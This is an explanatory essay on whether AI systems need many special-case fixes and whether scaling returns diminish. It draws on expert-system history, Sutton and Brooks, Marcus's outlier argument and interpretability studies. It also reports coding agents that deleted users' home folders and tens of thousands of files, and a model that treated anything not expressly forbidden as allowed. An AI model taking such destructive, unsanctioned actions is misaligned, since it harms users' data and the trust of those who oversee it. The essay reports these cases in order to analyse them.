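# Do AI systems need many special-case fixes to work reliably, and do the returns from scaling them diminish?

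## What exactly is being claimed?

Nearly all artificial intelligence in use today relies on machine learning. To build a chatbot, for example, engineers set up a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training program then changes those numbers until the function does well on a vast number of examples, so engineers do not write the steps by which the chatbot answers a question. Much of the progress of recent years came from using more parameters, more data, and more compute, which is the amount of calculation that goes into training.

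Two claims recur among people who doubt that fast progress will continue.

The fixes claim is that a learned system becomes reliable only as people add special-case fixes to it. A special-case fix, or patch, is a change that corrects one kind of failure. It can be a written rule, a line in a prompt, added training data, a training task or code around the model. The claim rests on an assumption about transfer, which is improvement on tasks or failures that a piece of training did not target. If transfer is weak, the number of fixes grows roughly in step with the number of kinds of situation a product must handle, whereas strong transfer may let a few corrections cover thousands of situations. The amount of patching also depends on how reliable the system must be, since a tool that is allowed to fail once in twenty tries needs far less than one that is allowed to fail once in a million.

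The returns claim is that adding compute, data and parameters brings ever smaller gains, so progress from scale alone will flatten. The second part of this claim follows from the first only with further assumptions.

The claim that AI systems need many special-case fixes is often made together with the claim that returns from scaling diminish. In *Breaking news*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks generalise poorly to cases unlike their training examples. He concludes that there will always be outliers, that no amount of data will ever be enough, and that returns will diminish. This argument is coherent, but only because it attributes both problems to the same cause. Without that shared cause, either claim could be true even if the other were false.

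### How a product is made, and where a fix can go

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had deleted files it should have left alone. The model was running as a coding agent, issuing commands on the user's computer and reading the results in a loop until the task was finished. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads engineering on OpenAI's coding tool Codex, explained what usually happened in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reposted. The model tried to set up a temporary folder by changing HOME, the variable that holds the address of the user's own folder, and mistakenly deleted the user's folder instead. Most cases occurred when users had given the agent full access and were running it without the usual protections.

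A developer can step in to stop this kind of thing at five points, which follow the order in which a product is built.

In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of data. The result is the base model. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, regards modern AI as mostly this one simple process, and thinks everything later draws out abilities the model already has. A special-case fix at this stage is a change to the data. Developers might add documents that show how to set up temporary folders safely, or filter out old forum jokes that recommend erasing the whole disk. The change has no effect until the next training run.

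Post-training covers all training after pretraining that shapes how the model behaves. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and rewards make successful behaviour more likely. A simulated task with an automatic grader is called a training environment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model, describes one such fix. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made while they were working. During reinforcement learning, it therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and it rewarded the model for not reverting them. It also built a new evaluation for this failure.

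OpenAI knew about this problem before the deletions of July 2026. Its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, had a section headed "Avoid data-destructive actions", and so did the card for GPT-5.2-Codex a month later (OpenAI, 2025). The deletions do not show that the training failed, because reverting somebody's edits and mishandling HOME are different mistakes, and nobody outside the company knows how many deletions the training prevented. We would expect this sequence if fixing one mistake does little to prevent similar ones, but also if the training helped a good deal and millions of users ran into the mistakes that remained.

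A system prompt is a set of standing written instructions placed before every user request, and a fix here can be as small as a sentence. Alongside the training, OpenAI added instructions to Codex so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. After the July deletions, it also began updating its "developer message", which serves the same purpose, Techzine reported. Such a fix takes little effort and can take effect immediately, but the model may not follow the instruction.

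The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, manages what it reads, runs its loop and limits its actions. *The Nine-Second Database Deletion* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for Codex users, includes a short script that checks the text of each command against four patterns before it runs and blocks the command if any of them match. One pattern is "rm -rf /", which on Unix-like systems begins a command to delete a folder, given by its full path, and everything in it.

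Vaughan's rule is strict, but a dangerous command can easily fall outside it. The command "rm -rf $HOME" contains none of the four patterns, because the rule checks the command before the system replaces the variable with the folder's address, which contains the slash. The rule would therefore have let the July mistake through if the model wrote it in this ordinary form. It would also block a harmless clean-up of a folder under "/tmp". Codex's sandbox, by default, confines all edits to the current project folder, however the model writes the command. This is a general limit rather than a special-case fix, so not everything in a harness should count as a patch.

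The human fallback is the last layer, for failures the others miss. Codex users can approve commands that need to run outside the sandbox, and sensible users keep backups. A fix here changes when the software requires a person's approval or what that person can restore afterwards. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case from September 2026 in which this layer was missing. Claude Code, the coding agent of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, deleted 48,218 working files in under two minutes, along with the stored history the developer might have used to recover them, and he had no remote copy. The story is based on one Reddit post that has since disappeared.

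Developers often address the same failure both outside the model and in its training. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* describes a model that sometimes deleted and recreated a file when it could not apply an edit, which does no harm unless something interrupts it halfway. OpenAI planned to limit risky sequences of edits within a week and to train the habit out of later models. Counting rules can therefore mislead anyone judging how many fixes AI systems need, because outsiders can sometimes inspect prompts and harness code but hardly ever training data or training environments. A shorter prompt may mean that the model needs less correcting, or that the corrections have moved into training.

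### Missing abilities and boundary rules

Some fixes supply an ability that the model lacks. Others specify a permission, a preference or a safety boundary, and would be needed however capable the model was. Only the ability fixes are evidence about the limits of learning.

The deletion in September shows a missing ability. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, a Czech report on the same Reddit post, Claude Code had written a clean-up script that was meant not to follow symbolic links, which are entries that look like folders but point somewhere else. The test folder contained 614 "junctions", a Windows feature that works much like symbolic links, and the script followed them into the live files. Claude Code had handled the common type of link but missed the rare one. Adding a line about junctions to the prompt would be an ability fix, because a better programmer would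 not need it.

Even the most careful contractor would need to be told something like "ask before you delete anything outside this project", because skill alone does not reveal what an owner is willing to lose. A rough test of whether a rule makes up for a lack of skill is whether a flawless expert, new to the job, would still need to be told it.

Both kinds appear in Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026). An agent built on the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to end long tasks too early as it neared the limit of how much text it could take in, so engineers added code that cleared its working text. The next model they used, Opus 4.5, didn't do this, which made the code useless. The article also recommends that a person confirm actions that are hard to reverse, and that advice still applies however skilled the model becomes.

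Where a fix is made doesn't determine what kind of fix it is. When OpenAI prepared codex-1, an earlier coding model, it found that its existing training data on refusing harmful requests carried over to related coding tasks, such as building a website to sell illegal drugs. It still wrote a more detailed policy and new training data for requests to develop malware. This is a boundary rule, even though it is applied through training data, because it concerns what OpenAI wants the model to refuse rather than whether the model could write malware.

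Real incidents are harder to classify than the test suggests. By Sottiaux's account, the July deletions were a slip, which makes them a matter of ability. But OpenAI had warned in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was too eager to finish tasks and tended to treat anything the user had not expressly forbidden as allowed, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли* (Sizov, 2026). That sounds like a problem of permissions. But working out unspoken limits is itself a skill, and people hire assistants partly for it. If developers must keep spelling out things that any sensible newcomer would have guessed, those rules are ability fixes even though they look like permissions, and they count as evidence for the fixes claim.

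### Diminishing returns, plateaus and scale alone

Testing whether the returns from scaling diminish requires a measure of gain. The usual measure for pretraining is loss, also called log-perplexity. It is the average negative log of the probability a model gives to the actual next token in text it was not trained on, and lower is better. Some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, so loss has a floor above zero, and the loss above that floor is called reducible loss. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data and training compute.

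Returns diminish when each further unit of input brings a smaller gain than the one before. A plateau is a different thing: gains over time fall to near zero. A toy formula shows how far apart they can be. Let a score S rise by one point whenever compute C grows tenfold:

$$S = \log_{10} C$$

Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 more units and raises S by one point. The next point takes 90 more units, and the one after that takes 900. Returns per unit fall tenfold with each point, which is steep by everyday standards. But if compute itself grows tenfold every two years, S rises by a steady half a point a year for as long as that growth lasts. Diminishing returns therefore lead to a plateau only if the inputs stop growing or there is a ceiling nearby.

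An apparent ceiling can also come from the measure. Pachocki notes that the tests researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, and a score close to full marks can hardly rise, however much the model improves. He expects that loss will likewise seem to slow as it nears its floor, whose position nobody knows, while small reductions in loss come with larger leaps in ability. The slowing follows from there being a floor, but the larger leaps are his conjecture.

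"Scale alone" means more compute, data and parameters, with the method and the quality of the data held fixed. Progress also comes from better algorithms, cleaner data, new kinds of post-training and better harnesses. According to Pachocki, chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, raised abilities drastically without lowering loss at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and credits almost all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 to post-training and reasoning. Rapid progress is therefore compatible with diminishing returns from scale alone.

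### Four combinations

The claim that AI systems need many special-case fixes is about how far a correction made in one situation carries over to others. The claim that returns from scaling diminish is about how much improvement each extra unit of input brings. Either claim can be true or false regardless of the other.

*Steady returns, many fixes.* OpenAI in 2026 roughly fits this description. Cotra and Denain (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that its pretraining loss had been falling about seven times faster since early that year than in 2022–2025. In the same year, its engineers were addressing file deletions with changes to the prompt, the permission settings and the harness. The fit is loose because the loss figures are by date, not compute, so they show quick gains over time but not the gain per unit of compute, and because some of the fixes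 were boundary rules.

*Diminishing returns, many fixes.* Marcus thinks the outliers never run out and each new batch of data covers fewer of them.

Returns from scaling can diminish even when a system needs few special-case fixes. Dictation software, for example, might need ten times as many recordings each time its error rate is halved. Each improvement would then take more data than the last. But every new batch would improve the transcription of all accents at once, without anyone writing rules for a Glaswegian accent.

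*Steady returns, few fixes.* Suppose each larger training run makes a coding agent better across the board. The confusions over HOME and junctions disappear without anyone training against them, and so does a third mistake, which Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes. In that incident, a script correctly flagged the home folder as dangerous to delete, then deleted it while cleaning up after the test, because both steps used the same variable name.

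### Why forecasters care, and who holds what

If every task needs its own engineering, automation spreads task by task, as fast as people can collect data, build environments and write rules for each job. Otherwise, one improved model can enter many occupations at about the same time. Whether scaling has diminishing returns affects how soon such a model arrives and what it costs.

Critics of pure learning, such as Marcus, think that today's kind of neural network will never be reliable and that general intelligence needs approaches that generalise better beyond their training data. Believers in scale, such as Pachocki, expect further progress in pretraining to bring new and largely unforeseen abilities across many fields. A more practical group thinks that present methods work, but that reliability has to be built separately for each field with purpose-built data, training environments and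 harnesses. Others accept that scaling alone brings smaller gains than it used to, and expect new methods, some of them found by AI systems, to make up the difference.

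## What happened to hand-written rules in earlier AI systems?

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers and companies put much of their hope for useful AI in expert systems. Engineers built these systems by interviewing specialists and writing down what they knew as rules of the form "if this is the case, do that". The systems did little or no learning, so people had to make every improvement by hand. They show how much work it takes to make a system reliable when correcting one case doesn't automatically correct others.

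### XCON's growing rulebook

The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used an expert system called XCON to check its customers' orders. Buyers of its VAX-11 computers chose from a wide variety of parts, and some orders left out essential parts or combined incompatible ones. Technical editors used to catch these mistakes, and many attempts to automate their work had failed, according to Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company. John McDermott, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, began writing the program in late 1978 under the name R1. It completed each order and drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together, as McDermott explained in *The Formative Years*.

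R1 kept a list of facts about the order and the half-finished layout. On each cycle, it looked for rules whose conditions matched those facts, carried out one of them and updated the list. For instance, if the layout contained a certain device, a rule might add the controller that the device needed.

McDermott's team could not collect all the rules in advance because the specialists had trouble listing exceptions, though they could recognise one when they saw a bad diagram. KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned history that draws on the developers' papers, describes a late 1979 test in which six experts checked the program's work on 50 orders, spending one to two hours on each. The developers then corrected the faulty rules and ran the orders again. Digital put the program into regular production in January 1980.

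The rulebook kept growing. KubeDojo's counts come from a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) is the source of the last figure.

| Date | Rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979, demonstration | about 250 | KubeDojo |
| 1980, delivery to Digital | about 750 | Polit |
| End of 1980 | about 850 | KubeDojo |
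| Around 1981 | about 1,000 | Polit |
| 1982 | about 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| November 1983 | about 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

Soloway and colleagues report that about half of XCON's rules changed every year. With 6,200 rules, that is roughly 3,100 a year, or twelve every working day. XCON still did its job satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and Digital was writing a successor in a new rule language, RIME, to make maintenance easier.

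Much of this growth is weak evidence that AI systems need many special-case fixes to work reliably, because Digital kept expanding XCON's job. It added the VAX-11/750 in 1981 and two more product families in 1982, and by November 1983 the program could configure every system the company sold in significant volume. The products also kept changing. Wright (1993) cites an estimate by Digital that 40 to 50 per cent of the program's product knowledge changed each year. Even a flawless engineer would need to be told about a new disk drive, so a rule describing one doesn't correct a lack of skill. According to KubeDojo, missing or incorrect rules could become rare after years of use, while missing component descriptions and product changes kept causing problems.

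Unlike a good engineer, XCON could not read the new drive's manual and work out the consequences, so a person had to turn each change into rules and then check how those rules affected the others.

### Why one more rule meant checking the others

In a system like XCON, a rule can apply whenever its conditions match, so a new rule may apply in situations its writer never considered or change facts that other rules depend on. Suppose Digital starts selling a disk drive with a built-in controller. An old rule adds a controller to any order that contains a disk drive. The unnecessary controller takes up the last slot, so another rule adds a second cabinet. Both rules had worked until then, and the engineer who entered the new drive described it correctly.

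The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of rules. Among *n* rules, the number of pairs is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

As the rulebook grew about eightfold, from 750 rules to 6,200, the number of possible pairs of rules grew about 68-fold, from about 281,000 to about 19 million. This overstates the work, since most pairs never interact. McDermott had organised the rules by subtask, which confined many changes to one part of the rulebook. Somebody still had to know which pairs mattered, and that was difficult because the purpose of a rule is usually not well specified, as Yen, Juang and MacGregor point out in *Using Polymorphism to Improve Expert Systems Maintainability*. The same problem arose outside Digital. *Maintaining an Expert System for the Hubble Space Telescope Ground Support* (Lindenmayer, Vick and Rosenthal, 1987) describes a program that turned astronomers' proposals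 into detailed observing parameters, and there too, anyone adding a rule had to ask what else it would affect.

Maintaining the rules took skilled labour. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. Digital's engineers needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain XCON themselves. The company later trained maintainers with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

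### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

Expert systems also had little to fall back on when no rule fitted. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, explain that programs that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for large real-world problems, so practical ones mostly relied on ready-made tactics. Their knowledge served a single task, and the limits of its validity were often unstated.

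The computer scientist Douglas Lenat proposed writing down the missing background knowledge. His project Cyc, which began in 1984, was the largest attempt to record common sense by hand, in statements as basic as the fact that people carry a full glass the right way up. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd presented it in 1986 as a way to overcome both brittleness and the slow work of extracting knowledge from experts. Its staff entered millions of statements over the following decades, but Cyc never became the shared foundation for AI that Lenat had hoped for, and today's chatbots acquired most of their knowledge from text. This is strong evidence against writing out common sense by hand, but it doesn't settle how many hand-written corrections a model needs after it has learned from text.

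### Where learning and search replaced rules

In the 1970s, the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. The statistical methods won, according to *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by the reinforcement-learning pioneer Richard Sutton. Sutton writes that this began a long trend in which statistics gradually took over language processing. He adds that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, later made speech recognition much better with even less built-in human knowledge.

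In machine translation, statistical models trained on translated texts replaced hand-written grammars and dictionaries, and neural networks later replaced the statistical models. The rest of language processing changed in a similar way. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* notes that earlier systems relied on rules informed by linguistics, while OpenAI's GPT-3 and its successors use generic designs trained on vast amounts of data.

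The chess program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 won mainly by searching very deeply through possible moves, and learning played only a small part. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Success in Go came twenty years later, from combining search with learning from self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself. AlphaZero, a program by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, learned both games this way, without human openings or strategy.

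Sutton gives no error rates or costs for any of these contests. His history is good evidence about which methods won, but it can't show how much human work the winners still needed.

### The bitter lesson and Brooks's reply

Sutton turns this history into an argument about where researchers should put their effort:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more of it becomes available.
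2. Building human knowledge into a system helps in the short term, but it takes time away from other work and tends to complicate the method, so that extra computation is harder to use.
3. Search and learning continue to improve as computation grows.
4. In the long run, therefore, general methods that exploit computation overtake methods that depend on built-in knowledge.

Sutton's claim about built-in knowledge is an observation about how research tends to go. He concedes that building in knowledge and making use of computation need not conflict, but says that in practice they do. His conclusion also depends on more computation continuing to become available. It does not require constant returns, because a learning method with steeply diminishing returns can still overtake a set of hand-written rules that has stopped improving.

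Sutton calls the world's complexity endless, so he wants people to stop writing it down and instead build methods that can discover it. He and Marcus agree that there are more cases than anyone could list, but they disagree about whether a learning method can cover the cases nobody listed.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argues that the human effort had moved elsewhere. His main example is the convolutional neural network, then the standard design for recognising images. Its designers built in the assumption that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, because learning this from examples would have taken many times more computation. He adds that for most problems a person still had to design a suitable network and training routine.

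Brooks makes the same point about data. One network mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign, a mistake he thinks no human would make, because people know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white. Engineers might correct this with a better training set, but people would have to create that set and encode what they want the network to learn in its labels. Brooks thinks this builds in knowledge as much as writing a colour-processing stage would. The example is a little unfair, since researchers had placed the tape to fool the network.

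The rest of Brooks's reply concerns the resources that neural networks require. People can often learn from a few examples, while a network needs an enormous number, and only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs. Chips were improving more slowly. A self-driving car used about 2,500 watts for computation, compared with 20 for a human brain, and chip designers had to tailor hardware to particular networks to reduce power use. Brooks concludes that a fair comparison must count all the resources a solution requires, including human ingenuity.

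Brooks is right that human work is still needed, but not all of it consists of special-case fixes. The assumption about objects in a picture is human knowledge, but it is also a single design decision that helps with every image. Even a thousand such decisions across a field would be far easier to maintain than XCON's rulebook if each served millions of cases. Training data better supports the claim that AI needs many special-case fixes, at least when engineers collect a new batch for every failure they find. Brooks's point about designing a network for each problem applies less now, because developers use much the same kind of network for many language tasks.

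### What learned systems brought with them

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley and colleagues at Google (2015) apply the software engineering term "technical debt", meaning the extra work later that results from building something quickly now, to machine learning. They estimate that a mature product might be at most 5 per cent machine-learning code and at least 95 per cent "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose learning software.

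Learned systems have a similar problem to XCON's interacting rules. A model combines all its inputs, so changing one may shift the importance of the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "changing anything changes everything". For example, if an input has always been slightly wrong, the model will have learned to compensate, and its predictions will get worse when another team quietly corrects the input.

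The closest thing to a special-case fix in Sculley and colleagues' account is the "correction cascade". A team has a model for one problem and needs a solution to a slightly different one, so it trains a small second model to adjust the first model's output. Someone may then add a third on top. Each layer is quick to build, but it depends on the mistakes of the layers below, so improving the bottom model can make the whole system worse. They suggest either giving the original model the information it needs to tell the two problems apart, so that it learns the correction itself, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

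This account comes from experienced practitioners, and its 95 per cent figure is a rough guess about mature systems, not a measurement. Most glue code also isn't a special-case fix, since it would be needed even if the model never made a mistake. Still, the account shows that a company can have plenty to maintain after replacing rules with learning.

### The limits of the precedent

Strong historical evidence shows that learning works better than hand-written rules for tasks like recognising speech, which people do well without being able to say how. Applying that lesson to general-purpose models is harder.

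Games are a particularly favourable case. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence*, Brooks agrees that brute force freed chess programs from handling special cases one by one, but points out that chess is a closed world in which no unexpected piece can appear on the board. For AI systems that work in the open world, he expects a long tail of special cases that takes decades to find and fix, unless their makers carefully restrict where people use them.

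Speech recognition is a partial counterexample, because nobody can list every accent, background noise and new surname in advance, yet learned systems outperformed hand-written rules there too. But a person who dictates a message can correct a wrong word before sending it. Brooks observes that most successful AI products have a person somewhere who compensates for the mistakes. Speech recognition therefore shows that learning can handle great variety, but not that it can reach very low failure rates without human help.

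Sutton's examples also come from fields in which learning or search had already won by 2019, which makes the trend look more universal than it might in a list of all attempts. Most of those systems did only one job, so engineers could improve a speech recogniser without checking whether it had become worse at other tasks. A general-purpose model uses the same parameters to draft contracts and edit code, so a correction made for one task might improve the other, worsen it, or have no effect on it.

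## Why might a learned system face an endless list of special cases?

Most products have to handle a few kinds of situation constantly and a huge number of others only occasionally. Statisticians call the rare kinds a long tail. Each hardly matters by itself, but together they can make up a good share of what a product has to handle. According to the long-tail argument, a learned system works on the kinds of situation it was trained on but is unreliable on others, so its developers have to keep finding rare situations and adding fixes for them one at a time, without ever finishing.

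### Marcus's outlier argument

Marcus developed the core of this argument in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), a paper about neural networks as models of the human mind. The argument relies on a concept he called the training space. Each input to a network is a list of features, such as whether a certain digit is 0 or 1. An input lies inside the training space if all its features appeared somewhere in training, even if the combination is new, and outside it otherwise.

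Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, illustrates the idea by asking what 1111 becomes if 1010 becomes 1010, 0100 becomes 0100 and 1110 becomes 1110. When he informally tried a similar puzzle on adults, they consistently copied the final 1, although every example had ended in 0.

In the 1998 paper, Marcus tested whether a small network could learn to copy ten-digit binary strings. It did when he trained it on all 1,024 strings. When he left out every string ending in 1 and then gave the network one of those strings, it copied the first nine digits but changed the final 1 to a 0. Marcus accepted that this was a reasonable inference from the examples, but it was not the one people make.

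The failure follows from the way training adjusts the network. For a connection from unit *i* to unit *j*, the change at each step is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, \delta_j \, a_i$$

where *a* is the activity of the sending unit, *δ* is the error signal at the receiving unit and *η* sets the size of the steps. If a digit is always 0 in training, its activity is 0 and its connections never change. For an output unit, the error signal depends only on that unit's own mistakes, so learning to copy the first nine digits does nothing for the tenth. The same goes for words if each word has a unit of its own. A network could learn to complete "an X is an X" for 999 words, Marcus argued, and still fail on the thousandth.

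The cognitive scientist Jeff Elman, whose sentence-predicting network was one of Marcus's targets, replied the same year in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*. He didn't think it was a serious flaw that a network can't handle a feature absent from its training. Cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes don't develop the brain cells that respond to them either. He cared more about familiar words in new positions, and trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never the object of a verb. Early on, its predictions after "the girl talks to" followed the raw counts in the training sentences. After 10,000 training trials, it predicted "boy" as a possible object, because "boy" had appeared in many of the same positions as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob".

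Marcus had already described a success like this and thought the network had succeeded for the wrong reason. His own network at first accepted both "Susan" and "Mary" after "John blickets", a phrase with an invented verb. With further training on "John blickets Susan", it became less and less likely to accept "Mary", whereas a person would continue to accept it.

These experiments used tiny networks, and Marcus's proof covers only the designs of that time. Today's language models use a design called the transformer, which can copy an earlier word directly to a later position. They also break unfamiliar words into familiar pieces, so they can easily complete "a blicket is a".

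In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, from 2022, Marcus described a Tesla on Autopilot that drove towards a worker carrying a stop sign and slowed only when the human driver stepped in. The system could recognise people, and stop signs in their usual places, but it failed on the combination. If "person" and "stop sign" count as features, that scene lies inside the training space as Marcus defined it in 1998, and he had left open how well networks generalise there. So the proof can't explain the Tesla's mistake. His newer argument rests on observed failures, and how much they matter depends on how common they are.

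In *Breaking news*, Marcus concedes that current models are not literally look-up tables and generalise to some degree, though not enough in his view. Brooks similarly argues that an AI system needs training for every one of a million rare events unless it has general abilities. People use such abilities, which have nothing to do with driving, to deal with a tumbleweed or a sheet of styrofoam on the road. Brooks also calls each fix "AI-complete", meaning that it would take a complete and more powerful AI system to make it. That would make the fixes very hard, but a system general enough to supply one would presumably supply many others.

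### What the rare situations cost

A worked example shows how quickly the list grows if every kind of situation does need its own fix. Rank the kinds from the commonest down, and suppose that the *k*th has probability

$$p_k = \frac{C}{k^2}, \qquad C = \frac{6}{\pi^2} \approx 0.61$$

where *C* makes the probabilities add up to 1. The product fails on each kind until somebody fixes it, and the developers fix the commonest kinds first. After *K* fixes, the share of situations that still end in failure is

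$$\sum_{k>K} \frac{C}{k^2} \approx \frac{0.61}{K}$$

A hundred fixes leave about 0.6 per cent of situations unhandled, and a thousand leave about 0.06 per cent. Each tenfold cut in failures requires ten times as many total fixes.

The result depends heavily on how fast the probabilities fall. If they fall as 1/k^1.5, rare situations make up more of the total, and the share left over shrinks only in proportion to 1/√*K*. Cutting that share tenfold then requires about a hundred times as many fixes.

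| Situations still unhandled | Fixes needed if probability falls as 1/k² | Fixes needed if it falls as 1/k^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | about 10 | about 160 |
| 0.6% | about 100 | about 16,000 |
| 0.06% | about 1,000 | about 1.6 million |

If the *k*-th most common situation occurs with frequency proportional to 1/*k*^*a*, with *a* greater than 1, and each fix handles one situation, starting with the most common, then each tenfold cut in the failure rate multiplies the number of fixes needed by about 10^(1/(*a*−1)). When *a* = 3, that factor is only about three, so a long list of rare situations isn't always a serious obstacle.

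Developers also have to come across a situation before they can fix it. A situation with probability *p* takes 1/*p* trials on average to first appear, and after that many trials there is still a 37 per cent chance that it hasn't. In the 1/k² example, the hundredth kind appears about once in 16,000 trials and the thousandth about once in 1.6 million. If a team fixes each kind of failure only when it first occurs, about 0.7 per cent of the situations that come up after 10,000 trials will still be of a new kind, and about 0.07 per cent after a million. Reducing that share tenfold therefore takes about ten times as many fixes and a hundred times as much testing.

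Elman's miniature language has the same property. It contains only 1,030 possible sentences, but some of its words are so rare that a random sample needs about half a million sentences before all of them are likely to appear.

Leaving 0.6 per cent of situations unhandled may be fine for a tool that suggests email replies. That share is far too high for a car, and it can be too high for an agent whose errors compound over hundreds of steps.

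### If one fix covers many cases

The calculation assumes that training on one kind of situation doesn't help with any other. Suppose a system trained on the 100 most common kinds also gets 90 per cent of the remaining situations right. Its failure rate falls from 0.6 per cent to 0.06 per cent, which would otherwise take 900 more fixes.

That greatly reduces the number of fixes needed, but the next tenfold cut in failures still takes ten times as many fixes if the system keeps getting 90 per cent of new situations right. That multiple falls only if the system generalises better as it learns more. If it gets 99 per cent of the remaining situations right after training on 1,000 kinds, failures drop to 0.0006 per cent, a hundredfold cut for ten times as many kinds. If it finds a rule that covers every case, it needs no more special-case fixes.

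Marcus and his critics agree that neural networks can generalise to some extent. The crux is whether generalisation stops improving, or improves too slowly to keep up with the reliability people want, as the long-tail argument requires.

The number of kinds of situation a system faces also depends on how it represents the world, not just on the world itself. Someone who understands that light objects blow about in the wind can treat a tumbleweed and a plastic bag as one kind of situation, while a system that has learned to recognise each by its appearance has to treat them as two. Marcus made the related point in 1998 that the training space depends on how a network represents its inputs. It therefore matters what trained networks have learned, and researchers can partly find out by examining their internal workings.

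### Rules and heuristics inside networks

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers the way a clock does, starting again from 0 after 112. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised a list. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

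By examining the network's parameters, Nanda and colleagues worked out how it did the sums. It turned each number into an angle on a circle and combined the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb), \qquad w = \frac{2\pi m}{113}$$

For each possible answer *c*, it then computed cos(w(a+b−c)), which is largest when *c* is correct. It added the results for five values of *m*, so the waves reinforced each other at the right answer and largely cancelled elsewhere. Removing those five frequencies reduced accuracy to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

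The network had therefore learned to handle some 8,900 other cases from about 3,800 examples, without a separate correction for any of them. The general method had developed gradually during the long period when test accuracy stayed low, and the network lost its memorised answers afterwards. None of this happened without regularisation, which keeps the parameters small during training.

Few tasks are better suited to finding a rule, because one exact formula covers every case and nothing unexpected can occur. The training set also had so many pairs that each number appeared many times, which puts the test pairs inside what Marcus calls the training space.

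According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues described grokking in 2023 as a competition between a memorising mechanism and a general one, in which regularisation favours whichever works with smaller parameters. Their theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has found the rule goes back to memorising if it continues training on too few examples. Also in 2023, Liu and colleagues found grokking outside algorithmic tasks. So training on more cases can change the kind of solution a network learns, and such a change would be needed for reliability to take less effort.

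A network that seems to have learned a rule can fail on rare cases. One such case in ordinary addition is a carry that has to pass through a long row of nines. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer to add whole numbers and checked its entire method, including edge cases, until it had no known way of failing. They then reused its parts in a model that could also subtract. But their task had a complete mathematical specification, which few real products have.

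Large language models look messier. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four of them, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, solved problems such as "226 − 68 =". They found that the models used a "bag of heuristics", or many simple rules, rather than a single algorithm or a memorised table. Individual units in the network, called neurons, responded to simple patterns. One became active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, while others responded when the first number was even. Each neuron slightly raised the score of some answers, and the correct answer usually ended up with the highest score.

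To test the explanation, they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points on problems where the heuristic applied, and by less on other problems.

The network's heuristics differ from the patches in the long-tail argument because each one has to serve many sums. For the smaller Llama 3 model, the researchers traced each operation to about 3,200 important neurons, while there are about half a million possible additions with answers of up to 1,000. Missing heuristics don't seem to explain the errors either, since problems the model got wrong had more relevant heuristics on average than those it got right. The heuristics sometimes failed to respond when they should have, or supported the correct answer too weakly, so adding another one for each failure wouldn't address the cause. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that better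 arithmetic may need fundamental changes to training or design.

They also warn that their results may depend on how a model reads numbers. The models they studied treat a number such as 226 as one unit, whereas the method children learn at school works digit by digit.

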